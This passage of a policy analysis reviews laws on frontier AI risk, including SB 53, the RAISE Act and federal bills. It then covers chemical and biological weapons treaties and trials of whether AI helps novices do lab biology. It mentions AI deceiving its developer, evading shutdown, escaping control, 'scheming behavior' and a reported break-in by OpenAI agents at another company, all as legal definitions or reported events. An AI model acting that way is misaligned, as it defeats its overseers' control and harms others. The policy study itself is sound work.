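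### The compute line and the company's own thresholds

The duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Supporters quoted in an analysis from the California Legislature argued that companies training at that scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars, so the law would reach only developers with ample resources. This is a good argument that those developers can afford to comply, but it isn't evidence about which models are dangerous. The largest version of ESM3, the protein model discussed in the previous section, was trained with about one-hundredth of the threshold amount, so the duties don't apply to it, however much it could help an attacker.

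Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The state sets no thresholds and does not have to approve the ones developers choose. The act does not forbid releasing a model that crosses a threshold.

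The act adds a legal duty for large developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer that fails to do so, or makes a materially false statement about its compliance, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

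This arrangement rewards vagueness, because a company that promises to stop when a model shows "significant" ability can usually defend whatever it did, while a company that names a test and a score can be shown to have broken its promise. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for these companies, at 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer in this group.

### Loss of control as a reportable incident

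SB 53 separately defines a "critical safety incident", where loss of control has a different meaning. The term covers four kinds of event: unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; and deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk (described in the first section).

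SB 53 sets the threshold for loss of control at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage when a company assesses risks in advance, but at a single injury when it reports an incident. The statute does not define "loss of control" for incident reports. Read literally, the incident definition covers a frontier model that runs a warehouse robot, fails to respond to a stop command for a few seconds and bruises a worker. The state would learn little about catastrophe from a report of such an ordinary industrial accident.

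The definition also misses events that matter more. A model that openly broke out of its developer's systems and destroyed $900 million of data, without injuring or deceiving anyone, would probably not qualify, because the harm is too small for a catastrophic risk and of the wrong kind for a loss of control. Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, raise a more basic objection in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. A company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event shows increased risk, until someone has investigated. The law makes these findings a condition of reporting, although reports are supposed to supply the evidence for them. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology, and security failures, whether or not anyone was hurt. This seems right,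 since a report need contain little more than a date and a short description.

The act's whistleblower protections use slightly wider definitions. They apply to foundation models generally, including those below the compute threshold, and they count the theft of model weights as a critical incident even if it causes only property damage. An employee of a frontier developer may therefore be legally protected for reporting a danger that the company has no duty to report.

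### The case for SB 53 and the case against it

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, presented it as a way to turn existing promises into law. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntary commitments to test their models, and he argued in a California State Senate press release that making these binding would create a level playing field. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, add that the law is meant to generate evidence for later, better-informed rules. On this view, it is reasonable for SB 53 to set no limit on risk, because nobody yet knows enough to set a good one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

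This argument relies on evidence from the companies, which weakens it. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year supports the objection. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear" whether any company was complying, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

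Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, and no penalty is publicly known. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into a break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company in the summer of 2026, but the Office of Emergency Services considers the event below the law's reporting threshold. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed.

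Updating the definitions will be slow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the attorney general revise the definitions that decide who is covered. Under the final act, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature each year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The annual review covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", which present most of the difficulties.

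### Other American texts compared

The other American proposals differ most in what they require before loss of control counts.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | When loss of control counts |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in September 2024 | A duty to maintain a kill switch, before any loss of control |
| SB 53, California | In force | Evasion tied to mass harm, for risk assessment; any loss of control that injures someone, for reporting |
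| RAISE Act, New York | Signed and amended; takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress | Bill, text dated July 2026 | Evasion tied to mass harm, for risk assessment; any loss of control, for reporting |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Congress | In a Senate committee | Any of seven kinds of behaviour, six of them without any mention of harm |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Congress | Bill, unveiled in September 2026 | The ability to disempower humanity, even if the system never uses it |

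SB 1047, Wiener's first attempt, would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, to have outside auditors check their safety practices every year, and to keep a means of shutting a model down. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. The bill would therefore have burdened the developer of a very large model that only summarised documents, with little benefit, but would not have covered a small model specialised in biology, however much it helped an attacker.

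When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that its compute threshold could cover harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. He called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Eight members of Congress from California had told him that the dangers were "hypothetical". SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10²⁶ threshold and so still misses small specialised models. It dropped the audits and the kill switch, which reduced the burden on developers of harmless large models. Wiener and other supporters of SB 1047 now describe the veto as a mistake that delayed mandatory audits.

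New York's law was first designed separately from California's but ended up similar. The original version covered models that passed both the 10²⁶ threshold and a training cost of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December 2025, and the amendment containing them became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines catastrophic risk and critical safety incidents in nearly the same words as SB 53, so the argument about scattered public information would apply to both laws.

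The California and New York laws differ in the procedures around their definitions. California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives it 72 hours, starting when the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot gain time by declining to reach a conclusion. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers there must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs, even if their only frontier model has no weapons knowledge and no access to the outside world. The New York act exempts academic research on AI models at accredited universities in the state, so it would not cover a frontier model that escaped from a university laboratory. That gap is small as long as universities cannot afford to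 train models at this scale.

### The federal bills

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on the day Newsom signed SB 53. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough. They include acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals and subverting shutdown mechanisms. Only the last of the seven, unpredictable behaviour that is "harmful to humanity", mentions harm. The definition therefore covers the first section's chatbot, which ignores an instruction to keep its answers short. It does not cover the hospital model that nobody dares to switch off, as long as that model keeps doing what its operators intended.

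The definition's breadth causes fewer problems than it would in SB 53, because the bill would not penalise developers for how their models behave. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios and "scheming behavior". Developers would face penalties of at least $1 million a day for refusing to take part or for deploying a model without taking part. But if any departure from an instruction counts as an incident, the likelihood is close to 100% for every model, and the data cannot distinguish a careless assistant from a dangerous one. To tell them apart, testers would have to report the seven behaviours separately and grade their severity, which the bill does not require.

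The bill also treats weapons loosely. Its definition of an adverse incident includes a "risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government, but the bill does not mention uplift or name any type of weapon. It is doubtful whether the wording covers someone who wants to poison former colleagues but is not hostile to the government.

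FedScoop reported that Hawley's stated aim was "common-sense testing and oversight" to better inform Congress and the public. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that compulsory disclosure backed by penalties amounts to regulation in practice, although the bill gives the department no formal power to regulate developers and no new funding. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the bill's referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day it was introduced.

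The U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, stays much closer to California's model. It keeps the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion and the three kinds of conduct, but changes two phrases. Loss of control would count as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt, which would close the gap that Arnold and Llerena criticise, though the term still has no definition. The bill also replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". This removes the argument about which expert to use as a standard, but it gives developers a defence that SB 53 denies them. A company could claim that its model's help is publicly available whenever a competitor's chatbot offers the same help to anyone who asks. The bill retains California's separate exclusion for public information, which does not count foundation models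 as a source, but the new phrase has no such limit.

The bill would also let an official in the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold, but not lower it. If better algorithms let developers train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, Congress would have to lower the threshold itself.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar define superintelligence by a system's capabilities. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, or AI that someone could easily modify to have such capabilities. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill counts a system as superintelligence only if it can work alone for long periods, can match humans in most fields, and could change itself in ways that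 might escape human control. Under the Sanders and Casar definition, human-level performance across many fields is enough, so a model that reached it would be illegal even if it accepted every correction and shut down whenever asked.

The bill also lists "precursor" traits, so that the ban applies before superintelligence exists. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Some overlap is hard to avoid. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, for instance, treats long unsupervised work as one of the marks of superintelligence, and companies already market agents for their ability to do it. A list of precursors can give early warning, but a permanent ban needs a more exact test because no later stage corrects its errors.

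The definition of superintelligence would not cover a mediocre model that a power company had built so deeply into its control systems that no one could stop it in time. The danger in that case comes from the model's permissions and setting, which a definition based on capability does not cover.

Sanders and Casar say the ban is needed to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares much of their concern. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary, but he rejects a permanent ban by the United States alone.

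### Federal pre-emption

No federal statute has yet displaced these state laws. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions President Trump's executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute on its own.

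The more serious threat to the state definitions is a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years after enactment, it would pre-empt state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). No member of Congress has introduced it. When the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, any of the federal bills that has not passed will have to be reintroduced.

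On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in California's legislature to strengthen SB 53, and Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit how much computing power companies can devote to AI research and development and could cap how fast capabilities advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports both bills and says AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. If Congress enacted the Great American AI Act as drafted, it could conflict with some of the new Californian requirements before they had produced any evidence.

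## The weapons treaties and the special problem of chemical uplift

Governments defined chemical and biological weapons in two treaties long before SB 53 and the European code. Both definitions depend on what someone intends to do with a substance. An AI model answers millions of people with different intentions, so lawmakers could not simply copy the treaties' test.

### The general purpose criterion

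The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and is overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Article II defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and even then their types and quantities must fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

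A water company, for example, may store chlorine by the tonne, because disinfecting water is a peaceful purpose that needs large amounts. The same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon if its owner intends to poison people with it. Quantity is also evidence of intent. A laboratory that keeps a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks has a protective purpose, but that purpose could not explain several hundred kilograms.

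Inspectors cannot investigate the intentions of everyone who owns a toxic chemical, so the convention also has schedules, which list particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. A chemical that is not listed can still be a chemical weapon. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was a chemical weapon because of its purpose, although member states added Novichok agents to the schedules only in 2019.

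The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar test. *CWC Article by Article*, a US government analysis, summarises the treaty as a ban on biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. But the convention has no inspection body, and its scientific support is thin. In February 2024, 38 experts from 32 countries met in Trieste to try out a scientific advisory body for the convention, according to the IAP, a network of science academies. Nearly two years later, INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) still recommended that governments consider creating a source of expert advice on AI for the treaty's members.

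Toxins fall under both treaties, because living things produce them but they act as chemicals.

### Control lists

Export officials need something easier to apply than a purpose test. The Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls, keeps lists of sensitive chemicals, biological agents and equipment. An official can check a shipment against these lists without knowing what the buyer intends.

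Lists go out of date, however. Botulinum toxin is on the Australia Group's list and the US list of select agents. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that in 2013 researchers reported a new subtype whose genetic sequence differed substantially from those of the seven known types. They kept the sequence out of public databases so that attackers could not use it. The toxin was still listed by name, but a company that screened DNA orders against published sequences might not have recognised the new sequence.

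The problem may be larger in chemistry. According to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a temporary group of experts, thousands of potential compounds related to known chemical warfare agents may be about as lethal yet fall outside current controls.

Some AI developers use lists too. *BatGPT-Chem* describes a chemistry model whose developers tried to remove toxic, addictive and explosive compounds from its training data. They searched for molecules named in public safety data sheets and in China's catalogue of controlled drugs, and for warning words in the accompanying text. The search flagged 0.0002% of entries. An auditor with the data could repeat this check, but the low count could mean either that the data were nearly clean or that the search missed a lot, and lists cannot include poisons that nobody has yet described.

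Filters on a model's answers can also block legitimate science. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes software that blocks dangerous chemical and biological answers, and exemptions for customers who need such answers for their work. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. Anthropic vets these users by hand because a vaccine researcher and an attacker can ask about the same topics.

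### From the substance to the model and its user

A purpose test suits people who hold chemicals, because investigators can infer their plans from what they bought and how much. A general-purpose model has no single purpose. It can give the same explanation of how nerves work to a pharmacology student and a poisoner, and an explanation has no quantity that would make either look suspicious. The model is also not a chemical weapon itself, because besides chemicals, the convention's definition covers only munitions, devices and equipment "specifically designed" for chemical attack.

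Article I of the convention forbids states from assisting anyone, in any way, with a prohibited activity, and states must apply the same prohibitions to people under their jurisdiction. But it is doubtful that a developer "assists" an attack by selling a chatbot to a customer whose plans it does not know. The new AI laws avoid this difficulty by focusing on a model's effects. SB 53 refers to expert-level assistance, and the European code refers to lower barriers to entry. A developer can study both before release without knowing who will misuse the model.

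The purpose test is still useful for controlling access. The OPCW experts suggest that companies selling AI tools for planning chemical synthesis could verify who their customers are and, where appropriate, why they want the tools. They also propose a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as making toxic chemicals "without legitimate context" or hiding one's identity while asking sensitive questions. The OPCW can only encourage these measures, because it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

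Remote laboratories complicate the question of who holds the chemical. A customer of a "cloud laboratory" sends instructions over the internet, and machines at the provider's site do the work. A customer with a hostile purpose may therefore never touch the chemical, which is held by a provider with no such purpose. The OPCW experts warn that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may then give only a partial picture. The provider's records of who ordered what become more important.

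Regulators could also list abilities instead of substances. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) proposes targeted tests for abilities that could significantly help with high-consequence misuse, and the OPCW group thinks a similar approach may suit chemical synthesis tools. Such a list would not need updating each time someone described a new molecule, but testers would still have to decide what level of ability is too high.

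### What the Urbina study showed

The best-known demonstration of chemical risk from AI is a 2022 study by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, which began as a thought experiment. The researchers took a drug-design model that normally avoids toxic molecules and changed its goal to finding them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* recounts that the model generated tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a news release from one researcher's university, presents the study as a "wake-up call" for drug discovery companies.

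The study showed how easily someone could redirect a tool built for medicine. It did not establish that any of the new molecules was dangerous, because the toxicity figures were predictions and nobody made or tested the molecules. It also did not show whether an attacker could produce, store or spread them.

It also did not measure uplift, since it had no comparison group. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) calls the idea of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre", "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This objection is strong when the attacker is a novice, because someone who cannot make a known agent gains nothing from a list of new ones. It is weaker for a skilled chemist who wants to avoid controls. A new molecule intended for an attack would be a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, but it would not be on any schedule,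 so inspectors and suppliers would be less likely to notice it. The OPCW experts recommend that the organisation explore using similar tools to find such gaps first.

The new AI laws would probably not cover a model like Urbina's. Like the protein model ESM3, it is too specialised for the EU's usual test and almost certainly far too small for California's.

### Why the evidence on chemical uplift is thin

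The main concern with chatbots is that they could help someone make a known chemical agent. The OPCW report lists the traditional obstacles as tacit knowledge, meaning skill acquired through practice, and access to precursors, equipment and suppliers. It concludes that AI tools can make planning a synthesis easier and quicker. A 2026 review, *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, concludes that the need for equipment, regulated ingredients and tacit expertise still limits the risk, but that models are gradually overcoming these barriers.

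The size of the uplift also depends on who uses the model. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes laypeople who can buy only from ordinary shops, committed small groups with some specialist equipment, and states. Its example of a small group is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Small groups probably have the most to gain from a chatbot because they may have money and equipment but lack expertise, whereas a layperson would still need a laboratory and a state can hire its own chemists.

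Developers have published little that would test this. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July survey of seven developers, found that only one had published a human uplift trial, and that trial concerned biological weapons. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its November survey, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), describes one developer's tests as covering all four CBRN types, but of the three sets of multiple-choice questions it names, two are about biology and the third includes some chemistry.

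The imbalance is clearest in Anthropic's February 2026 report. A table of results on "chemical and biological weapons capabilities" contains five kinds of evidence, all about biology. Anthropic also pays outside researchers to look for weaknesses in the safeguards that block chemical and biological answers, but the eight harmful questions it gives them are all biological.

When Anthropic first introduced these stronger safeguards, it made biological weapons a major focus because of their potential consequences. The February report adds that a chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to cause catastrophic harm, which would give the authorities chances to intervene.

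Some invented figures illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a model triples the chance that a chemical attack succeeds, from 1% to 3%, and that a successful attack would cause 60 casualties. Expected casualties per attempt rise from 0.6 to 1.8. Suppose it also triples the chance that a biological attack starts an epidemic, from 0.01% to 0.03%, and that the epidemic would cause 100,000 casualties. Expected casualties per attempt rise from 10 to 30. Expected casualties triple in both cases, but the biological attack adds about 17 times as many.

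By September 2026, Anthropic was including chemistry in its human-run tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one. Both judgements treat chemical and biological weapons together, and the card's automated weapons tests are all biological. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of the higher threshold, but notes that only three experts gave feedback on chemical uplift and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of either chemical or biological risk.

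Three experts are too few to rule out much. If each had made one independent attempt to get dangerous help and all three had failed, that result would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An expert's written opinion contains more information than a pass or a fail, but it depends more on who the expert is.

Chemical uplift would be hard to measure even if companies prioritized it. Tests in which people make a harmless substitute for a chemical weapon leave out the danger to the maker, which might stop an amateur. Written tests don't account for the difficulty of buying regulated ingredients. Testers also have good reason to withhold detailed results, because an attacker could learn from them.

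### Whether one category can cover both

Anthropic no longer uses the full CBRN category in its analysis. Its February report concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up their development, whereas the main obstacle to radiological and nuclear weapons is getting the materials. By the same reasoning, chemical weapons probably fall between biological weapons and radiological or nuclear ones, because an attacker needs both expertise and controlled ingredients.

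Chemical harm also depends more on quantity than biological harm does. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, observe that automated laboratories typically handle small quantities, which limits the scale of most chemical accidents. Organisms can reproduce, so a small amount may still do great damage, especially if it is a pathogen that spreads between people. A test of chemical uplift should therefore measure how much of a substance a person could make, as well as whether they could make any.

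California's SB 53 gives chemical weapons more weight than Anthropic's ranking does. A single chemical attack could exceed the law's casualty threshold and still be far smaller than a pandemic. A developer that tests mainly for pandemics could therefore miss a risk that the law requires it to assess.

A shared chemical and biological category still makes sense for telling developers what they must examine, because toxins belong under both headings and separate duties would invite arguments about which one applied. The shared category is a poor basis for thresholds and published results, because a joint verdict can rest on extensive biological tests and very few chemical ones. A joint label can also obscure the omission of chemistry. In INHR's recommendations, the part headed "AI x chem-bio threats" contains only proposals about biology.

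The European code requires measurable tiers for CBRN risk as a whole, but it does not appear to prevent a developer from setting separate chemical and biological tiers. With separate tiers, the developer would have to show what evidence it had for each.

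## Trials of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology

There is more evidence on biological uplift than on chemical uplift, partly because researchers have measured how many novices succeed at tasks in a biology laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The trial found no significant difference in success rates between novices who could use AI models and novices who had only the internet. But it was too small to reliably detect a doubling of the success rate, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

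### The Hong trial

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area, most of them undergraduates. About half had backgrounds in biological subjects, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups, so a difference in results would probably come from the AI models or chance rather than from who was in each group.

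The control group of 76 people could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions to forums. The researchers blocked chatbots, messaging apps and AI summaries in search results. The other 77 people had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that screen for dangerous requests. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI before the random assignment.

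The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had five tasks: measuring out small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of a genetic molecule in a sample. Together, these tasks resemble the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal but no method, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

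The main measure, which the researchers registered before the trial began, was how many people completed all three core tasks (the cells, the DNA and the virus). Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

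Results on individual tasks tended to favor the AI group. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. But this comparison leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance of a fluke result.

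After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI would raise success at a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They also divided the tasks into steps and found that, at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group had completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the figure as 16 of 17. Both counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because people must complete the steps of a task in order, so a group that leads early will tend to lead at later steps too.

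Hong and colleagues conclude that the models gave novices a modest benefit but did not substantially increase the number who completed complex procedures. The industry-funded Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design. The advance registration and blind judging also make it hard to see how a funder could have influenced the main result.

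The researchers note that they supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also simplified some tasks and kept them separate, so nobody had to carry a project from beginning to end. They warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst a leading model could do, because models and people's skill in using them are both improving.

### How many people a trial needs

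Suppose 5% of unaided novices can complete some difficult procedure, and a regulator wants to know whether a model doubles that to 10%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

Here *a* is the success rate without AI, *b* is the rate with AI, and *p* is the average of the two. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. With *a* at 0.05 and *b* at 0.10, the trial needs about 435 people per group, or 870 in all.

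The number depends heavily on the size of the increase, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | About 1,470 |
| 5% | 10% | About 435 |
| 5% | 15% | About 140 |
| 5% | 25% | About 50 |

With 77 people per group, a trial would detect a doubling of novices' success rate from 5% to 10% only about one time in five. Otherwise, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the model had doubled the success rate. A null result in a trial of this size therefore does not show that a model is safe, but it is evidence against very large effects, since a trial as big as Hong's would almost certainly have detected a jump from 5% to 25%.

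Hong and colleagues' trial had less statistical power than they had planned. From pilot work, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect that difference. The tasks were much harder than expected. Using the success rate they observed and a test that looks only for improvement, they estimated a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

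A regulator who wants evidence of safety needs to know whether the data rule out a dangerous effect, which depends on the upper end of the confidence interval. A significance test only shows whether the data rule out zero effect. If the true success rate were 5% with or without AI, a trial would need about 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of excluding a rise of five percentage points. The regulator would also have to decide beforehand how large a rise matters, and neither the European code nor SB 53 gives a figure.

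Researchers can learn more from a small trial by measuring a task that more participants complete. About half of Hong's internet group succeeded at the cell task, so a modest change in that success rate is easier to detect than one in the full sequence. But someone who can keep cells alive is still a long way from producing a virus, so a developer that reported only the easier outcome would be measuring a smaller barrier than the one the law is concerned with.

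### Cheaper measures

Most evidence about models and biology comes from written tests. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions on laboratory methods and diagnosing failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part of the test. According to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities in early 2025.

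Anyone reporting a score on such a test should specify which questions were used. The Beam report uses only the questions without images and warns that its result is not a score on the whole test, most of which requires images. Leaving out the image questions could matter a good deal in biology, where beginners often ask what something looks like under a microscope.

A low score on a hard written test is fairly good evidence that a model cannot coach a novice through laboratory work, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can. According to a METR post by one of the Hong trial's co-authors, companies used to rely on models scoring below experts to help rule out danger. Leading models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the tests no longer help rule it out.

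Some researchers test people and models together on a computer, which is closer to real use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores for comparison, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. The effect of AI on novices' accuracy is statistically clear and far larger than any effect in Hong's data.

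The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether people without a scientific background can write instructions for recovering a virus from its genetic material. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that people using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 1 to 4, and multiplying those by 4.7 would give a success rate of about 54%, which is a large increase but less than three times the internet group's rate. Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* makes the common mistake of reading odds as likelihood when it describes success as "almost five times more likely".

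AISI had some AI-written protocols carried out in a laboratory, which confirmed that its scoring of them was sensible but did not test whether novices could follow them. AISI has also studied how people use models in the laboratory, and Transformer reports that novices succeeded at hard tasks in AISI's internal studies. AISI said it hoped to publish more of that work. Until it publishes the success rates of a comparison group, the finding indicates that novices can do the tasks, but not how much the AI contributed.

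In planning exercises, people write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. In 2025, Anthropic ran one in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. These exercises cover the whole route to a weapon, including parts that no laboratory trial could ethically include. But nobody carries out the plan, so the penalty for an error that would make it fail in practice depends on the grader's judgment.

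Earlier studies of planning found much smaller effects. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that a red-team study by the research institute RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. An OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild improvement, which was also not statistically significant. Both studies date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies found larger effects, but their tasks and scoring differed as well as their models, so the results cannot be compared to measure a trend.

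### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

Zhang's fourfold effect and Hong's null result are compatible because they concern different activities. It would help regulators to know why a good answer on a screen may not lead to a result in the lab, since some of the obstacles will shrink as models improve.

Part of the loss comes from the person asking the questions. Experts write the questions in tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, using the right technical terms and including the details that matter. A novice may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. In Zhang's study, models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. In Hong's study, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Yet the people who used the models most did no better at the cell task than those who used them least, so encouraging novices to ask more questions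 would probably not have changed the result.

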